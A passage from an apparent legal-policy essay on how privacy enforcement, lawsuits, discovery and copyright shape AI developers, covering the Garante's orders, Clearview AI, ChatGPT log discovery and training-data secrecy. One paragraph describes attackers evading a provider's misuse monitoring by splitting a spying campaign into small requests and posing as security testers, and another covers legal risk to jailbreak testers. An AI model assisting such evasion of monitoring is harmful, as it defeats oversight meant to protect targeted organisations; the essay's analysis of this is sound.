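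Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority will take up the alleged breaches. In the commentary *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes that it will. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can, because its power comes from an establishment that did not exist when the conduct took place. The data breach supports their doubt, since OpenAI's 72 hours to report it ran out the day before the Irish subsidiary was created. If they are right, a company could launch first and open a European office when regulators begin to act, and no regulator could punish it for what it did at the start.

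A single first-instance judge issued the judgment, and PPC Land noted in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. The judgment removed the fine that was supposed to establish what the law requires, but it left the emergency power intact. Colla listed urgent provisional measures among the exceptions to the one-stop shop, though the GDPR limits them to three months. Any national authority can therefore still issue the kind of order that changed ChatGPT.

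No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators have had more effect by applying pressure without a final ruling. In June 2024, the Irish authority persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta waited almost a year. That August, it took X to court over the use of posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both companies kept building models from other data, so these interventions affected the models' training data much more than their rate of improvement.

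### Measuring the effects of the ban

Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub. They reported that the Italian programmers' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around internet blocks.

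The revised study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached a very different result. It used data on over 36,000 users to compare Italy with Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before and after the ban. Experienced programmers showed no systematic change overall, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT, and were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days after the ban.

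Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to faulty code they could not recognise. That is plausible for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but we can infer little from it about today's models. The study covers only a few days just before Easter, and programmers could still use GitHub's AI assistant or reach ChatGPT through a VPN. The first version of the paper reported that output halved. The second version replaces it, and the change between the two is a good reason to distrust that earlier result.

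Losing ChatGPT seems to have affected financial analysts more. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during Italy's ban. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign that investors were less well informed.

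Both studies measure some of the ban's downsides, but neither measures whether children saw fewer harmful answers or whether anyone's data was safer, so they cannot show whether the ban was worth it.

### Replika and emotional harm

The Garante had already used the same emergency power on 2 February 2023 against Luka, the American company behind Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile adults, since the app claimed to improve users' moods, sometimes gave sexual replies, and had no working age check. It argued that Luka had no valid legal ground for using children's data, because the company relied on a contract that a child cannot make.

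This argument fits the danger to children fairly well. It applies much less to a lonely adult who becomes dependent on the app, because an adult can make a contract. Data protection law required Luka to explain what it did with the data and to have a legal ground for doing it. A company could meet both requirements and still design a companion that discourages users from leaving.

Luka restricted erotic role play the same month. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the order played a part. Many adult users reacted as if they had lost a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide helpline details. Luka later restored the old behaviour for existing customers. An abrupt change meant to make a companion chatbot safer can evidently hurt the people who depend on it most, and a privacy regulator has no particular expertise in preventing that.

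In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, partly because its age checks were still inadequate. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, another service for talking to invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* (2026), a news agency report, lists weak protection for children and a late impact assessment among the faults. Companion chatbot companies should now expect the Garante to ask about age checks and advance risk assessments, even though its fines are small.

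### False statements and the duty of accuracy

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb, an Austrian privacy group, has used this requirement to challenge chatbots that make things up. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the date only by also blocking other information about the person.

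Noyb's second complaint, filed with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, was about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, mixed with correct details about his home town and the number of his children. A later version of ChatGPT that could search the web did not repeat the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

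OpenAI's defence is that ChatGPT predicts likely text and warns users that it can be wrong. A joint task force of European authorities accepted part of this defence in 2024. According to the Garante's summary of the task force's report, training does not necessarily aim to provide accurate information, but users will probably believe the answers anyway. Developers therefore have to warn users, and the duty of accuracy still applies when they do.

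Reliability matters for safety, and this duty gives developers a legal reason to improve it. But the duty covers only statements about identifiable living people, so a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine does not breach this part of the GDPR. The easiest way to comply may also be a filter that stops the chatbot from discussing a particular name, which protects that person without making the model more truthful.

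### Blocking DeepSeek

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular chatbot in January 2025, many governments feared that the Chinese state could threaten national security by obtaining users' conversations or influencing the chatbot's answers. Several therefore banned the app from official devices. Italy's privacy regulator went further and acted against its use by the public.

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Cross-Border Data Forum described the order as still in force in March 2026. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about two months in 2025, until the company had made changes.

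Privacy law addresses part of the security worry, because the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, but it can do little about the model itself. DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so an Italian company can run the system on its own computers and send nothing to China. That solves the privacy problem, but any hidden flaw or dangerous ability remains in the model.

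In June 2026, about a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek separately because it had no European base. Christakis and Monga point out that, under the Rome judgment, DeepSeek could end every case still awaiting a final decision by opening a European base and having it recognised.

### Face recognition in Illinois

American privacy law depends more on private lawsuits, and the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act has produced some of the largest. The act requires written consent to collect data such as face scans, and each person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), about a theme park that took a 14-year-old's thumbprint, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a plaintiff does not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

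Facebook used face recognition to suggest the names of people in users' photographs. Illinois users sued in 2015, and Facebook eventually agreed to pay $650 million to settle. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, the company announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

This is one of the clearest cases of an old privacy law changing an AI system. The claim was about the harm people objected to, and Facebook deleted data far beyond Illinois. The lawsuit's role in that decision is less certain. Facebook cited public concern and unclear regulation, and a former employee had published damaging internal documents weeks earlier. The withdrawal was also not permanent, since Facebook's parent company, Meta, began testing face recognition again in October 2024, this time to catch fraudulent advertisements that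 use celebrities' faces.

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan counts as a separate violation, in a case that the restaurant chain White Castle estimated could cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature responded the next year by changing the law so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company.

### A share in Clearview AI

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites and sells the police a tool for matching a face against them. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined it €20 million in 2022. In the United States, a settlement with civil liberties groups stopped Clearview from selling the database to most private companies. People whose faces it had collected also brought a class action, but Clearview did not have enough money to pay what they might have won.

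The parties agreed instead to give the class a 23% stake in Clearview's value, worth $51.75 million at the $225 million valuation used in the settlement. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025. The class gets its money if Clearview goes public or someone buys it. A court-appointed official can instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue over a period ending in September 2027.

| Value of Clearview | Class's 23% | Other owners' 77% |
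|---|---|---|
| $112.5 million | $25.9 million | $86.6 million |
| $225 million | $51.75 million | $173.25 million |
| $450 million | $103.5 million | $346.5 million |

The people who objected to Clearview now gain if it succeeds. A new law that halved the company's value would cost them about $26 million, and doubling its sales to the police might double their payment. Few individuals would change their views over this, because with 500,000 claimants, each would receive only about $100 before lawyers' fees at the settlement valuation. The incentive is stronger for whoever manages the stake, since they have to seek a good price for the class. Under the revenue option, the class would gain from extra sales even if Clearview made a loss on them.

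The stake also gives the other owners no reason to behave differently. They keep 77% of whatever Clearview is worth, so the plan that would have made them the most money before the settlement is still their best one. A charge for each photograph would give them a reason to change. Clearview has said that it holds more than 30 billion photographs. At one cent each, it would owe more than $300 million, which is more than the whole company was worth, so it would have to delete most of them.

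More than 20 state attorneys general objected to the settlement, largely because it did not restrict what Clearview could do. Defenders of the settlement could reply that a bigger award would have bankrupted the company and left the class with almost nothing, and that a buyer might then have acquired the database cheaply. The settlement may have been the best available way to compensate people, but it did not reduce the surveillance they had sued over.

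### Privacy claims without an injury

Most privacy laws do not offer what the Illinois statute does, and many suits fail because the plaintiffs cannot show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other suspects. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files, but no one outside the bureau had seen it. The Court compared this to an insulting letter left in the writer's drawer, and ruled that these people could not claim damages for the label.

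A person whose old blog posts are in a training set is in much the same position as those 6,332 people. The developer has the data, but the person may be unable to show that a model ever revealed it or that anything happened as a result. Courts ask whether the harm resembles one that judges traditionally recognised, such as publishing a secret or intruding on someone's private life. Copying a public web page does not easily fit either. State courts can set their own rules on standing, which is one reason the Illinois law has been so effective.

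In *P.M. v. OpenAI*, a class action filed in California in June 2023, the plaintiffs combined privacy claims with broader fears about AI. In a complaint of more than 150 pages, they warned of catastrophic risk to humanity. They sued under wiretapping, computer fraud and privacy laws, and asked for a freeze on commercial use of the defendants' products until safeguards were in place. They dropped the suit within three months. Judge Chhabria dismissed a similar suit in 2024, objecting that the complaint contained so many policy grievances that he could hardly assess the legal claims.

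### Wiretap suits against chatbot providers

Plaintiffs have had more success with the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against telephone tapping that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. It forbids an outsider to listen to a conversation without everyone's consent. People who talk directly to ChatGPT have trouble using the law against OpenAI, because OpenAI is arguably the other party to the conversation. The suits therefore tend to involve a chatbot or voice assistant that one company supplies to another.

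Federal judges in California disagree about whether the supplier is an outsider. Some treat it as a tool, like a tape recorder the business holds up to the telephone. Others treat it as an outsider if it could use the conversations for its own purposes, such as training. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called Verizon and other companies sued Google, alleging that its software had listened to their calls. The judge let the case proceed because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so.

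Courts had not settled the question by the start of 2026. In July 2025, the federal appeals court for California ruled for the shoe company Converse in a case about its website chat, but only because the plaintiff had no evidence that the chat supplier had read her messages in transit. That October, Judge Chhabria called the statute's language "a total mess" and urged legislators to rewrite it. A bill to exempt ordinary commercial uses passed the state senate and then stalled.

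### Reading conversations to catch misuse

The capability test could discourage suppliers from keeping conversations to look for fraud or malware, which is a useful safety practice. A supplier that keeps conversations can also train on them, so it risks being treated as an eavesdropper. A supplier that promises never to look at them has a better defence, but it knows less about how people misuse its product.

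In principle, European law handles this better. OpenAI told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interests to process data where necessary to prevent fraud, crime and abuse of its services. The GDPR allows that argument, but the company must delete the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose. It is difficult to determine how long a provider needs to keep a conversation.

The best argument for keeping conversations is that misuse may be spread across several that each look harmless. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers had divided the work into small requests and posed as security testers. A provider that deletes each conversation immediately, or cannot connect those from the same account, will have trouble noticing such a pattern. Published models have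 no provider to monitor their use, so monitoring is an advantage of hosted services, and privacy rules could remove it.

There is some evidence that privacy rules can hinder the detection of abuse. In December 2020 a change in European law extended confidentiality rules to online messaging, and Facebook stopped scanning Europeans' private messages for images of child abuse. Over the following months, reports concerning the European Union to the American centre that collects them fell by more than half. Legislators passed a temporary exemption in July 2021. The number of reports doesn't measure the amount of abuse, but at least some of the missing reports would probably have been useful.

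Privacy advocates have an equally serious argument. People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes, affairs and thoughts of suicide, and some will stop asking for help if they think a stranger may read what they type. Stored conversations can also leak, as happened on a small scale with the March 2023 bug, and governments can demand them.

Dangerous conversations are also rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent ones. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million daily conversations are dangerous. A detector that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones. Staff who read every flagged conversation would read about 1,000 innocent ones for each dangerous one. They could require stronger evidence before reading a conversation, but they would then miss more of the dangerous ones.

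Both arguments leave room for a compromise. Software can check conversations as they happen, and the provider can keep suspicious ones for longer and delete the rest after a few weeks. The provider can also bar its training and advertising teams from using anything it keeps for safety. California could write this into its wiretap law by exempting misuse detection if the provider uses the data for nothing else. This compromise would still miss some attackers who work slowly. Providers also can't guarantee deletion, because a court can order them to keep data. In the copyright litigation, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted.

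## What litigation reveals and what it makes companies hide

The judge who made OpenAI keep deleted chats was preserving evidence that the company might have to hand over in discovery. Until 2025 neither American nor European law required developers to publish what they trained on, so most of what the public knows about where developers got their books comes from discovery. Judge Alsup's account of Anthropic's pirated library in *Bartz* is one example. But most of the evidence stays with the lawyers, and fear of being sued may also lead companies to publish less.

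### What discovery has brought out

When OpenAI described its GPT-3 model in 2020, it listed two collections of books as "Books1" and "Books2" without explaining where they came from. Court papers unsealed in 2024 revealed that OpenAI had deleted both collections in 2022, before any author sued it. According to later filings, most of their contents came from the pirate site Library Genesis.

Discovery in *Kadrey v. Meta* showed how Meta decided to use pirated books. In emails that became public in early 2025, a Meta engineer wrote that downloading pirated books on a company laptop didn't feel right. According to another internal message, the AI team got approval to use Library Genesis after the question went up to "MZ", evidently the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

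The third example concerns what staff expected their products to do to other people's work. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) describes a memorandum unsealed in September 2026 in the New York litigation. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had written that AI products were already "largely substitutive" for publishers' work and would become more so. Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, called the copying perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". The publishers' lawyers chose these remarks from a very large record, so the remarks may not represent what most staff thought.

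None of this evidence is about whether the models are dangerous, because federal rules let a party demand only material that is relevant to a claim or defence. A newspaper suing over copied articles can ask how OpenAI chose its training data and whether ChatGPT takes its readers. It would struggle to justify asking for OpenAI's tests of whether its models can help people make biological weapons. When the legal claim doesn't closely match the danger, this limits what the public learns from the case as well as what the court can order.

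Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over its move away from its non-profit structure, and his suit produced evidence more relevant to safety. In a 2025 deposition, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. Whether a board can trust its chief executive matters more for safety than where the company got the novels it used for training. Musk's suit also revealed a journal by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The copyright plaintiffs then asked for it, and in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over portions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

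### Why most of the evidence stays secret

Under a typical protective order, each company marks its own documents confidential, and the other side must ask the judge to remove the label. In the New York litigation, only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts may read the chat logs. They may not disclose the logs without permission or use them commercially, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025). When authors suing OpenAI in California arranged to inspect its training data in 2024, they had to do it in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.

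A document is most likely to become public when a lawyer attaches it to a motion that could decide the case, because judges apply a strong presumption of public access to such filings. Even then, the parties can ask to redact parts of it. OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. The public copy of OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is redacted, and PPC Land reports that redactions cover traffic figures and revenue comparisons in the filings.

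A settlement before that stage usually leaves the evidence with the lawyers, who often have to return or destroy it. Anthropic settled after Alsup had ruled on fair use, so how it had built its library was already public. A developer with more embarrassing records would do better to settle earlier, and people outside the case would not learn what those records showed.

Settlements can also require disclosure. The 1998 tobacco settlement required cigarette companies to put millions of pages of internal documents online, and health researchers still use them. The plaintiffs in that case were states, which had a reason to want the public informed. An author or record company may reasonably prefer more money to making the defendant's documents public.

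Regulators can demand similar records under their own powers, but they must know what to ask for. An academic researcher has no such powers and would need a judge to change the protective order. This is a loss for safety research. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If the same share of conversations did, the 20 million that OpenAI had to give the publishers would include about 10,000 such conversations. Independent researchers could use them to check how often the chatbot answers badly, but the experts who have them are not allowed to share them. Many of the people who wrote those messages would presumably want that restriction.

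### The fight over ChatGPT conversations

The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery for Judge Stein, ordered OpenAI to keep all output that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* quotes the order and OpenAI's explanation of who was affected. The order covered people with free and paid personal accounts, small business teams and most companies that built products on OpenAI's models, but not large business and university accounts or customers whose contracts already stopped OpenAI from storing anything. The court rejected one user's attempt to intervene in the case to object.

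The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end this duty from 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those sent from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) also required it to keep saving output from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, most of them apparently news sites.

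Meanwhile, the two sides were arguing over which older conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample itself and produce only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' works. The publishers accused it of going back on an agreement, and OpenAI replied that it had never promised to hand over the whole sample.

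Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million on 7 November and refused to reconsider in December. She reasoned that even conversations that copied nothing were relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people generally do with ChatGPT. She accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but thought three safeguards protected it well enough:

1. The sample was 20 million conversations out of tens of billions.
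2. OpenAI would remove details that identified people.
3. The protective order limited who could read the logs and what they could do with them.

Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, reviewing them only for clear error. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 appeal ruling that stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls before a judge had separated out the relevant ones. Stein thought that case was different because the government had recorded those calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. He also found no rule requiring a judge to choose the least intrusive form of discovery, according to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider.

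Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. These logs predate the filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

The first sample helps OpenAI argue that copying is rare. In its September 2026 motion, OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million logs, or about one in 830,000. At that rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000. However, the unfiltered logs may show a higher rate, and a word-for-word count leaves out close paraphrases.

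### Weighing the privacy objection

OpenAI's best point was that a conversation can still cause harm after names are removed. In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) explained that its software was not designed to remove medical details, finances or trade secrets that did not directly identify anyone. Such details can sometimes identify a person indirectly. In 2006, the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

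Most of the logs were also unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were related, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI also objected that the Times had cited the same kind of private information to persuade Wang to protect the newspaper's own logs from a tool built on OpenAI's models.

Critics usually reply that OpenAI created the problem by collecting and keeping so much data. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy would not have gathered it all. Matthew Sag, a law professor, pointed out that the order did not make anyone's conversations public. The ChatGPT logs went to lawyers and experts whom a court could punish for leaking them, whereas AOL had posted its users' searches for anyone to download.

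This reply answers OpenAI well but not its users, most of whom had little idea how long the company kept their chats or who might see them. It also works only for the order covering the 20 million conversations, which dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and which OpenAI had kept as part of its normal business. The May 2025 order covered chats that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. In that order, the court reduced the privacy of millions of people at the request of copyright owners, though those people were not parties to the case and had done nothing wrong.

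OpenAI's plan to search the logs itself would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers would have had to trust the defendant to find the evidence against it. They had some reason to distrust OpenAI. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish it for allegedly misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its training data and logs, according to ABC News. They also allege that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it used internally to measure copying, according to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). A court would have to test these allegations. A neutral expert could have searched the 20 million logs and let both sides check a small random sample of the rest, which seems better than either side's proposal.

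The dispute also gives chatbot providers a reason to delete conversations sooner, since they can't be ordered to produce what they no longer have. That would protect users' privacy but make misuse harder to detect.

### Public to scrape, proprietary to disclose

In the same litigation, OpenAI defended both its users' privacy and its copying of other people's writing from the web. Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, argues that developers switch between copyright and privacy arguments to suit themselves. They call data public when they collect it and proprietary when someone asks what they used. Calling it public supports a fair use defence. It also weakens privacy objections, because American law gives little protection to information that people have already exposed.

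Her main example is OpenAI. The company has said publicly and in court that training on "publicly available internet materials" is fair use. But in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, one of the suits brought by authors, it resisted handing over a collection used to train GPT-4, partly because it considered the collection a "proprietary dataset". Anthropic told a court in 2025 that naming specific training datasets would cause it serious competitive harm. OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek might have improperly used ChatGPT's output to build a competing model, but did not sue.

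Solow-Niederman calls the underlying problem doctrinal collapse: two areas of law cover the same data, and the boundary between them has become too blurred to constrain anyone. Copyright exists mainly to encourage creative work, while American privacy law is mainly about individual control. A company that faces both will try to reduce its total costs, and copyright currently costs much more than privacy law does. Developers therefore either buy data from publishers and platforms or ask their own users to agree to new terms of service.

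Both methods favour large companies, and neither gives the people who wrote the material much say. Even a company that can afford licences may have few users to ask. Solow-Niederman compares Meta, which has more than three billion users on its social media platform, with the chip maker Nvidia, which sells mostly to other businesses. In 2025 Meta stopped letting owners of its smart glasses opt out of having their voice recordings stored, and its privacy notice allows it to use stored recordings to improve its products.

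She proposes that courts presume against switching, so that a party that had made one claim about its data could not make an incompatible claim later in the same case without a good reason. In a review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Stacy-Ann Elvy finds the argument convincing.

Courts have long protected valuable combinations of public information as trade secrets. OpenAI's web pages could be public while its selection, filtering and mixture of them were proprietary, so the two claims need not conflict. This argument is a better defense of secrecy about the mixture than of secrecy about the sources. If a company's list of sources would mainly reveal that it had used a pirate library, the company is hiding the list from copyright holders as well as competitors.

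The proposed presumption could also apply to plaintiffs. The Times wanted ChatGPT users' conversations while protecting those of its own employees. It could answer that journalists have a recognised privilege to protect their sources, which might count as a good reason. But a user who had asked ChatGPT about a divorce would also have a reasonable claim to privacy, and would have no lawyer in the case to argue it.

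### Do lawsuits make developers secretive?

A developer that publishes an honest list of its training data may give copyright holders evidence to sue it, and would be harder to sue if it published nothing. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model named Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic also used. The authors in *Kadrey* relied on that paper when they sued Meta in July. In March 2024, other authors sued Nvidia and Databricks over models whose public documentation could be traced to the same collection.

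When Meta released Llama 2, eleven days after the *Kadrey* authors sued, it described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. That suit came too late to explain the reduced disclosure, but authors and artists had already sued other developers. An email unsealed in *Kadrey* is better evidence, and shows that fear of liability was one of Meta's reasons for hiding a source. A product director who wanted to use Library Genesis listed steps to reduce the legal risk, including "we would not disclose use of Libgen datasets used to train".

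But OpenAI became secretive before most of the lawsuits. Its March 2023 GPT-4 technical report withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, training method and data, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge, a technology news site, that training data is technology and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not answer when asked whether the data included pirated material. Programmers had already sued OpenAI over a coding assistant in November 2022, so its lawyers were aware of the risk. But the risk of copyright lawsuits does not explain why OpenAI also kept the number of chips it used secret.

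The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, provides similar evidence. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build, release and monitor their models. In the December 2025 edition the average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Copyright suits may explain some of the silence about data but explain little of the silence about computing power. The researchers also changed the questions and added companies, so the fall in the average is only a rough measure of any change in secrecy.

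IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A commercial developer can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to companies that want assurances about what they are buying, and a developer that has been careful about its data has less to fear from describing it. IBM's score is therefore consistent with either explanation.

Competition probably explains most of the general secrecy about training data, and lawsuits give companies another reason to hide particular sources, especially pirated ones. If lawsuits were the main cause, developers should become more open once courts rule in their favour. Anthropic and Meta both won rulings in June 2025 that their training was fair use, and neither then published a full list of its sources. This is weak evidence, because those rulings did not bind other courts and left claims about piracy open. A final decision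 from the Supreme Court would be a much better test.

Companies facing lawsuits may also keep fewer internal records. In 2008 Google, worried about legal and regulatory investigations, set its employees' instant messages to disappear by default, and judges in later antitrust cases criticised it for losing evidence. An AI developer could do the same with internal arguments about whether a model is safe to release. There is no public evidence that a copyright suit has had this effect, but outsiders would find it hard to detect. Losing these records would be worse for safety than hiding a list of books, because the company's own staff couldn't consult them either.

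Secrecy about training data matters for safety even if the developer pirated no books. Outside researchers who don't know what a model was trained on can't tell whether it solved a test problem or had memorized the answer. They also can't check whether the developer removed detailed instructions for growing dangerous viruses.

### What disclosure laws have changed

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for any generative AI system that they offer to Californians and have released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must disclose the datasets' sources and approximate size, when they collected the data, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

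The law asks only for a "high-level summary" and sets no penalty of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic posted descriptions of broad types of sources, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users. A reader can learn from these that a company bought some data, but not whether it trained on a particular book or virology database. Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law.

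The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data on an official form. The summary must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer. The EU's AI Office can also demand detailed technical documentation without publishing it. This confidential access is probably more useful for safety, because a company has less reason to be vague when its rivals and potential opponents in court won't read the answer.

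Lawsuits and disclosure laws conflict. The more a company expects to pay for admitting that it used a source, the more carefully its lawyers will word the summary that disclosure laws require. A legislature could ease this conflict by barring plaintiffs from using the summaries as evidence, though authors would reasonably object that they want disclosure so they can find out about copying.

### The legal risk to independent testers

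Copyright can also discourage people from testing AI systems without the developer's permission. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, forbids anyone to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if they copy nothing. Software is a copyrighted work, so testers worried that getting around a chatbot's safeguards might break the law. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each violation, so someone who runs thousands of automated tests could owe a large sum.

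Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith research into security flaws, but it is less clear that it covers research into whether a chatbot is racist or gives dangerous advice. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

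The Copyright Office took the concern seriously but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. The Office found that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' terms of service, usage limits and account bans, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have removed them. The Office suggested that Congress or another agency might be better able to help.

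The decision partly helped testers, since it implies that using a cleverly worded prompt usually does not count as breaking a digital lock. But it does not bind courts, and a company can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. The federal law against computer hacking is also vague enough to worry a cautious university. In 2024 OpenAI accused the New York Times of paying someone to hack ChatGPT, because the newspaper had used prompts that allegedly broke the terms of use to make it reproduce articles. A graduate student facing such an accusation probably couldn't afford a legal defense, as the Times could.

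Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting it. Developers would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and report their findings responsibly. They would also promise not to close those people's accounts, and an independent body would decide who qualifies for this protection so that companies could not favour friendly researchers. The main objection is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. The proposal partly answers this by protecting only testers who follow rules on disclosure and privacy.

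Protection for people who test AI systems is so far voluntary and incomplete. Several developers promise not to sue people who report security flaws, but these promises do not always cover reports of harmful answers or prevent account bans. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published standard wording that AI developers can adopt to authorise good-faith testing. A developer that adopts it gives up only its own legal claims, so prosecutors and other companies can still act against testers. The Librarian of Congress is due to issue the next round of copyright exemptions in October 2027, but even broad exemptions would not stop a developer from banning a tester whose results it disliked.

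## How legal pressure changes the models

Testers and regulators see a model only after its developer has decided what it should learn and what it may say, and fear of liability affects those decisions too. A developer has four main technical ways to reduce the legal risk:

1. Choose or filter the training data, so that the model never sees text that could lead to a lawsuit.
2. Change the training, so that the model memorizes less of what it sees.
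3. Block answers that match protected text.
4. Remove particular material from the model after training.

A developer could in principle use the same methods on instructions for growing a dangerous virus, but they will do little for safety if they remove only the author's words. Copyright covers only the wording, not the facts that make a virology paper dangerous.

### How much of a book a model can hold

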